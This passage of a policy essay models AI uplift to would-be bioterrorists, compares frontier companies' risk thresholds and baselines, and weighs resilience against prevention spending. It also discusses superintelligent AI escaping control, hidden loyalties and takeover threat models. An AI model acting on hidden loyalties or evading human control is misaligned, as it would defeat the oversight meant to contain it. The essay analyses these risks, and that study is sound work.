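and a mean of about 2.7 million. The printed 2.5 million therefore looks like a mean, while the 0.15% and the 2,000 look like medians. Multiplying a median by a mean gives neither the median nor the mean of the result. With 1 million deaths per epidemic, the totals come to 1,500 and 10,500, which is closer to the printed figures but still not exact.

The same mixture seems to explain another oddity. For people without a PhD, the third quantity is 33% in one table and 26% in another. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's range of 10% to 70% has a mean of about 32% and a median of 26%. (The tables label this row as the share who would be caught, but the survey treats the same figures as success rates, and so does the calculation by group above.)

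The difference matters because "expected deaths" normally means the mean. If the simulated totals are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, which gives means of around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. Most of those deaths would come from a small chance of a very severe epidemic.

The intervals are wide. The 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Expected deaths range from 146 to 35,000 without AI and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both cases equally, such as how deadly an epidemic would be. The size of the increase is therefore less uncertain than the level in either case, and the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference.

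Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and their median deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. For the experts alone, the chance rises from 0.2% to 0.6% and deaths from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of 2,000 compared with Righetti's 12,000. All of them had read a draft, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's, yet some of their ranges for the same quantity still did not overlap. The totals are therefore unreliable, and the model is more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about and how much each one matters.

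### When weak actors overtake strong ones

In Righetti's figures, AI moves most of the risk from a small, skilled group to a large, less skilled one. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) describes when this should happen, using a model in which an attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Powerful actors, meaning those with more skill and resources, have a better chance at each step but are much rarer than weak ones. The model suggests that if a biological disaster did happen, a powerful actor would still probably be the cause. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

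A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a strong actor has a 90% chance at each step and a weak one 30%, that there are 1,000 weak actors for each strong one, and that both kinds are equally willing to try. Over *n* steps, the strong actor is

(0.9 / 0.3)^*n* = 3^*n*

times as likely to succeed as any one weak actor. With seven steps that is 2,187 times, so the strong actor is about twice as likely to be the culprit as all the weak ones together. With six steps it is 729 times, and the weak actors are slightly ahead. With four steps it is 81 times, and they lead by 12 to one. An AI that took over a few steps could therefore change who the main threat is, even if it gave strong actors no help at all.

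Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. If a plan has two steps that each have a 90% chance of success and one that has a 1% chance, the plan succeeds 0.8% of the time. Perfect help with both easy steps raises that only to 1%, whereas help that lifts the hard step to 10% raises it to 8%. The danger a model adds may therefore depend more on whether it helps with the hardest step than on how many parts of a test it does well on.

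Nelson returned to the subject in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a Time essay written with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and pay much less attention to states and terrorist groups. Tests for pandemic viruses are also a poor guide to other weapons, because making a chemical weapon or an explosive involves different work. Some companies publish results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with chemical weapons or explosives.

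Hersman and Nelson also identify a problem that no test can solve, which is that governments have classified intelligence about who might attack and companies have data about suspicious users, but neither has both. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances could combine the two. That would help estimate the share of people who attempt an attack, one of the weakest numbers in Righetti's model.

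Righetti has a reason for studying lone attackers, which is that they can do least today and so have most to gain from AI. The study also describes its estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk. That reasoning works for a comparison between novices and states, but it can miss the groups in between. Add 20 well-funded groups to the first table, and suppose that 1% of them try each year and that AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 30%. They add

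20 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 4,000 deaths a year

which is twice as many as the novices. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups suggests that the gap Hersman and Nelson describe is real. The lone attacker is the easiest case to test, because companies can recruit novices for a trial, but that does not make it the largest risk.

### Baselines in company rules and law

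An uplift figure also depends on which tools count towards *p*₀. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a paper from an industry body, lists the points at which its members' models would need more scrutiny or stronger safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. These were some of the main ones in May 2025:

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help is compared with |
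|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated |

Every threshold requires the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none specifies an amount. Righetti's figure of ten percentage points is one attempt to quantify it. Some companies also have thresholds for stronger actors, which partly answers Hersman and Nelson. Anthropic's next level covers substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, and Microsoft's covers help to experts with PhDs.

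OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which dangers to track. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI. The comparison covers scale, type of actor and cost, so a kind of attack that people can already carry out still counts as net new if AI makes it larger, cheaper or available to less capable people.

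The framework then sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, so this level measures uplift. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent". For hacking, the framework defines Critical by the model's own abilities, without comparing them with anyone else's. The model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

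A threshold of this kind has already had an effect. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. That month it tightened its security and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. An absolute threshold avoids arguments about the baseline, but the company that sets it still decides whether a model has crossed it and what to do next.

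OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the 2021 baseline for weapons. Its highest level for loss of control requires, among other things, a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". This criterion compares the model with the best individuals rather than with organised groups, and it doesn't factor in how many copies are running.

The same document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code lets companies define their own levels of risk, so they largely choose their own baselines. SB 53 is more specific. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but not risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. Other foundation models, the large general-purpose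 systems behind today's chatbots, don't count as "elsewhere", so a company cannot defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a model that gathers scattered public facts into a plan and corrects the user's mistakes.

### Risk that rises in small steps

A baseline that includes earlier AI models can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose that 1% of science graduates could do some dangerous laboratory work without AI, and that each of five new models adds two percentage points. After the fifth, 11% can do it, which is Righetti's threshold, and the yearly chance of an epidemic has risen about sevenfold on Righetti's other assumptions. But a company that compares each model only with the one before finds a gain of two points each time, and might reasonably call every release safe.

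Small increases are also much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, but only about 100 to detect the whole rise from 1% to 11%. So a trial comparing a new model with the previous one would probably find no significant difference, even if the danger were growing steadily.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem and suggests that a fixed baseline year can prevent it. Amazon's threshold is vulnerable to this problem because other companies' AI models are publicly available tools.

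For a single release, though, there is a good argument for counting existing models. If anybody can already use an equally capable system without safeguards, holding back another one protects hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the damage, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful the others are.

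Fixed baselines become harder to use over time. Researchers can't give a control group the internet of 2021, and today's search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Equipment also gets cheaper and teaching videos get better, so a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute those changes to AI. The Forum thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

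Companies could reasonably publish both how much danger a new model adds beyond existing models and how much AI has added in total since a fixed date. If they report only the first figure, nobody is responsible for the total increase.

### Limits on capability itself

A limit on how capable models may become would not need a control group. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits that could rest partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). To calculate it, testers take a text of *n* tokens and record the probability *q* that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Then

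loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *q*

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a member of METR who prefers it to counting computing power. Much of the progress in AI comes from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

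Pachocki proposed that each company promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November sets the limits relative to people, and would similarly require proof of sufficient safeguards before crossing each new limit.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because a company could stop training its base model just short of the limit, then use later training to add skills that loss doesn't measure. It could therefore comply with the rule and still build what the rule was meant to prevent.

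Human performance is also not a useful reference point for perplexity. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, when they still could not write a reliable program, so perplexity cannot be used to measure how far a model's other abilities exceed ours. Companies would need separate tests to find out what models can do at each perplexity score, and Pachocki's plan does allow for other measurements alongside loss. Even a rough limit of this kind could be useful for catastrophes that need superhuman skill, because trials on people cannot measure those at all.

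If OpenAI's proposed requirement for safeguards is binding, it does set a limit, because a company that could not prove its safeguards would have to stop. In that case, the education writer Stephen Downes was too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. People are becoming more capable partly because they use AI. If "people" includes a scientist working with the latest model, each new model raises the baseline for measuring the next one, so the limit rises as AI systems improve.

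## Dividing resources between defences

How to spend money on reducing the risk that an AI system adds depends on how much the spending would reduce that risk, as well as on how large it is. Spending may barely reduce a large risk, while a smaller one may have a cheap remedy that nobody has funded. Planners can fund actor-neutral defences, which work whether the attacker is a person, a state or an AI, or AI-specific defences, which act on AI systems themselves.

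*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar distinction. Most proposals for managing AI risk involved finding dangerous abilities in models and then changing how companies built or released those models. This gets harder as more developers can build such models, so the paper argued that society should also learn to avoid, withstand and repair the harm.

### Which defences cover which class

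| Class | Actor-neutral defences | AI-specific defences |
|---|---|---|
| Within human reach | Do most of the work: disease surveillance, software patching, independent auditors | Reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack |
| Needs obedient labour in quantity | Help if people still hold posts from which they can refuse | Matter most: audits for hidden loyalties, training to refuse illegal orders |
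| Needs superhuman skill | May slow an attacker down | Matter most: testing, safety training, model security, limits on capability |
| Without a plotter | Laws on tax, ownership and political rights | Rules on which jobs AI may take over |

Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether it was started by a cult, started by a government or came from an animal. For catastrophes that people could already cause without AI, AI-specific defences work mainly against weaker groups, because an AI's refusal to give advice doesn't hinder a state programme that never needed it.

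When a plot relies on AI's obedience, defenders have to work on the AI itself, so most safeguards against AI-enabled coups concern how the systems are trained and controlled. Defenders cannot prepare in detail for a plot that relies on AI's skill to find methods no human has thought of. They may have to prevent the system from acquiring that skill or from developing goals that would lead it to use the skill.

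Gradual disempowerment fits neither kind of defence well, because it needs neither an attacker nor a faulty AI.

The two kinds of defence are also becoming harder to separate. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is coming to rely on AI for its core functions faster than its operators can guard against the risks. If a power company's backup system runs on the same model as its main one, a fault in the model could disable both.

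### The next unit of money

Each extra dollar should go wherever it prevents the most harm. That may not be where the total risk is largest, because with most defences, each extra dollar prevents less harm than the last.

An invented example shows how the rule works. Two threats would each cost 10 if nobody did anything. People could carry out the first without AI, while the second depends on AI. Every unit of shared defence, *s*, cuts the first threat by about 10% and the second by about 2%. Every unit of AI-specific defence, *a*, cuts only the second, by about 8%. The remaining loss is

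10e^(−0.1*s*) + 10e^(−0.02*s* − 0.08*a*)

At the start, shared defence prevents harm at a rate of 1.2 per unit spent (1.0 from the first threat and 0.2 from the second), compared with 0.8 for AI-specific defence, so the first money should go to shared defence. This advantage disappears after about six units, and a planner should divide any further money equally between the two.

With a budget of 30, the best split is about 18 for shared defence and 12 for AI-specific defence, which leaves a loss of 4.3. Spending everything on shared defence raises the loss to 6.0. Spending everything on AI-specific defence raises it further, to 10.9, because AI-specific defence does nothing about the first threat.

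Doubling the second threat moves the best split to about 14 and 16. But the best place to start doesn't depend on size alone. If the second threat were 50% larger than the first, the first unit would still do more good in shared defence, yielding 1.3 rather than 1.2.

Nobody knows how often these defences really work, but the example shows which facts would change the answer and by how much.

### Attackers who choose

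The calculation assumes that each threat stays the same size whatever the defender does about the other. But human attackers can look for the weakest target. In a 1993 article, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Similarly, strengthening embassies reduced attacks on them, but assassinations of diplomats elsewhere increased.

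The political scientist Robert Powell analysed the defender's problem as a game in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007). The attacker strikes wherever the expected gain is greatest. The defender should therefore protect the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one, then protect both until they match the third, and continue until the money runs out.

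Suppose a single attacker in the invented example can choose either threat but not both. The defender must then minimise the larger of the two losses rather than their sum. The earlier split of 18 and 12 leaves a loss of 1.7 from the first threat and 2.7 from the second, so the attacker picks the second. An equal split of 15 and 15 makes both losses 2.2. Spending everything on shared defence would let the attacker cause a loss of 5.5.

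Attackers who are blocked from using one method may switch to another. This is a reason to spread money more evenly across defences than a simple sum of the risks would suggest, and to value measures that work against an attacker whichever method they choose. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed, but the cult killed people with sarin, and a police investigation could have stopped both programmes. The argument applies only to attackers who would be satisfied with more than one kind of attack, so it does not cover accidents or gradual disempowerment.

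### Forecasts of what safeguards can do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records how much some of these defences would help against biological attacks. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI.

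The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
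| The same, with safeguards on AI and on companies that make DNA | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their strongest models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would make it harder to trick the models into giving dangerous help. Major economies would also require DNA manufacturers to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

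The package combines an AI-specific defence with one that works against anyone who orders DNA, so the 0.4% does not show which part should get the money. If the two parts worked independently and equally well, adding the first would cut the risk from 1.25% to about 0.7%, and adding the second would cut it from 0.7% to 0.4%, so either would look less valuable to a government that already had the other.

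*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also recommends several layers of defence because no single measure is sufficient. It identifies the same two points, AI models and DNA orders, as places where policy could help most, and warns that current safeguards at both have gaps.

The forecasts are informed guesses. Most participants assumed AI would match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so within months of the survey. The 0.4% figure also depends on capable models staying closed, and companies keep releasing ones that anyone can download. It therefore describes what the risk might be under stricter policies, and is probably too low for present ones.

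More recent evidence pointed the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices. Their answers also moved closer together. They said the chance of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. So even then, in their view, much of the risk would come from people who did not need that help.

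### What the world spends

Cyber defence receives by far the most money. In July 2025 the research company Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. Most of that spending protects those organisations against ordinary crime, but much of it would also help against AI agents that use familiar methods.

American biodefence is much smaller and its funding is less steady. The Pentagon requested $1.61 billion for chemical and biological defence in the 2026 financial year. BARDA, the government agency that funds the development of emergency vaccines and treatments, has a budget of about $1 billion. The administration proposed cutting that by more than a third, but Congress raised it slightly instead.

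No comparable total exists for AI safety, partly because AI companies do not publish what they spend on it. The public figures outside the companies are small:

- Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025.
- Open Philanthropy planned in early 2025 to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months.

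Together these come to roughly $140 million, less than a thousandth of Gartner's figure for cybersecurity. CSIS says the Trump administration proposed cutting the budgets of both CAISI and its parent agency. Much larger sums may be coming. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would split the money or when it would spend it.

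A small budget for one kind of defence may be a sign that the next dollar would do more good there, but it isn't proof. If the world in the invented example had spent 29 units on shared defence and one on AI-specific defence, the next unit of AI-specific defence would prevent about two and a half times as much harm as the next unit of shared defence. This assumes that AI-specific defences work as well as they do in the example, and there is little evidence yet that some of them, such as audits for hidden loyalties, do.

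Also, no single planner could move money between defences. A shop buys security software to protect itself, and would not give it up to pay for audits of an AI company. Governments and charities have more freedom in what they fund, so the rule is mainly useful to them. They can look at what others already pay for and fund what is missing.

Governments sometimes spend heavily after an attack, but often on defences against the kind of attack that has just happened. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American biodefence funding rose from about $700 million that year to $4 billion in 2002, and it peaked at nearly $8 billion in 2005. Anthrax vaccine, which would not protect anyone against an influenza virus, later took up nearly half of the budget for the national medical stockpile over about a decade.

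### The case for resilience

In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that warm the planet and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would make extinction less likely whether or not an AI was the cause, because even an AI would have to use physical systems to kill everyone. Vermeer also supports AI safety research, since it would prevent smaller, more likely harms as well, but opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits too much to give them up.

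In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore need ever stricter controls, and one discovery that made training cheaper could undo them all.

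Their main precedent is the early internet, when self-spreading malicious programs caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds took major websites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving how they distributed updates. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders a great deal.

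The precedent is good evidence about software, which developers can patch within days. It is weaker evidence about biology, because vaccines take far longer, and it does not cover an AI system that itself plans against the defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful even for software and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now. They accept that temporarily restricting access to a new model can give defenders time. In their November manifesto, Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad range of defences, centred on resilience and including alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

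### The case for prevention

Yudkowsky and Soares think resilience would fail against a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in a Lawfare review, they compare such a fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The regiment would lose even if it had more and better horses.

*The Problem* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), by Soares, Yudkowsky and others, argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods. Part of its argument is that an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as people would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week, so any defence designed around known weapons would soon be centuries out of date. One reader replied in the comments that scientific progress does not come at a steady rate. The AI's lead over the defenders might therefore grow much more slowly, though it could still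 become too large for them to cope with.

If defence against superintelligent AI is hopeless, the remaining option is not to build it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban it now instead of waiting for another warning.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the comparison with cavalry. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that it gives only one side the benefit of powerful AI. He argues that defenders would have it too, making the attack much less certain to succeed.

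Yudkowsky answered in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that defences do not appear just because the technology for them exists. He said that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. The anthrax letters are a partial counterexample because they did lead to funding for defences, but that funding was concentrated on anthrax, which supports his point about preparing for new threats.

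### Testing both sides against the example

Each side's claims correspond to changes in the invented example. The budget is 30 throughout.

| Change to the example | Best split, shared and AI-specific | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 and 12 | 4.3 |
| Shared defence cuts the AI threat by 5.5% per unit instead of 2% | 30 and 0 | 2.4 |
| AI-specific defence has an even chance of failing completely | 26 and 4 | 5.9 |
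| Shared defence does nothing against the AI threat | 15 and 15 | 5.2 |
| The same, and the AI threat is 14 times as large as the other | 0 and 30 | 22.7 |

All the money should go to resilience if shared defences work a little more than half as well against the AI threat as against the ordinary one. That seems plausible for AI-assisted hacking, since good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026. It is much less plausible for an army of robots with a hidden loyalty. If restrictions are brittle, as Kapoor and Narayanan warn, the split should shift a long way towards resilience, but even a defence that fails half the time should still get a few units of the budget.

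Even if shared defences are useless against a superintelligence, half the money still goes to them, because the ordinary threat remains. Prevention gets all the money only if the AI threat is also about 14 times as large as the ordinary one.

Anyone who counts expected deaths can reach that ratio easily. Righetti's model of lone attackers implies nearly 60,000 expected deaths a year if the attackers have AI's help, or about 600,000 in a decade. A 0.1% chance of extinction in the same decade would mean about 8 million expected deaths, roughly 14 times as many. Other human threats would add to the smaller figure, but Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of extinction far higher than 0.1%. Their argument therefore depends much less on the size of the threat than on whether spending on prevention would prevent anything.

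The smooth curve in the example may not fit the kind of prevention they want. A ban that covers half the world's AI developers might achieve almost nothing, because the other half would carry on. Suppose that AI-specific defence has no effect below 25 units and cuts the AI threat by 90% once it reaches 25. If the two threats are equal, the best plan is to put everything into shared defence, which leaves a loss of 6.0, compared with 7.0 for funding the ban. If the AI threat is twice as large, funding the ban is better, leaving a loss of 7.9 compared with 11.5 for shared defence. The compromise of 18 and 12 is the worst of the three in both cases, because its AI-specific share is below 25 units and so has no effect.

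This helps explain why the two sides struggle to compromise. A fairly small disagreement about the size of the threat can shift the whole budget from one defence to the other, and splitting the budget would waste a large part of it.

The two sides agree, though, that governments are bad at preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government does not do these well. They say restrictions on a few companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, while Yudkowsky doubts that the defences will arrive in time. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, are pessimistic about both approaches in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They note a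 deep reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. They also think that safeguards on models are notoriously brittle and that an AI outside human control might be impossible to deter.

Weak governments are a problem for prevention too. A worldwide ban would need rival states to agree to it, inspect each other and comply for decades, which is harder than funding disease surveillance at home. One critic in the discussion of *The Problem* called a halt expensive and risky, but strongly agreed with the institute that governments should first build an "off switch", the ability to stop AI development quickly. An off switch would cost far less than a halt, and governments could build it without first settling how likely extinction is.
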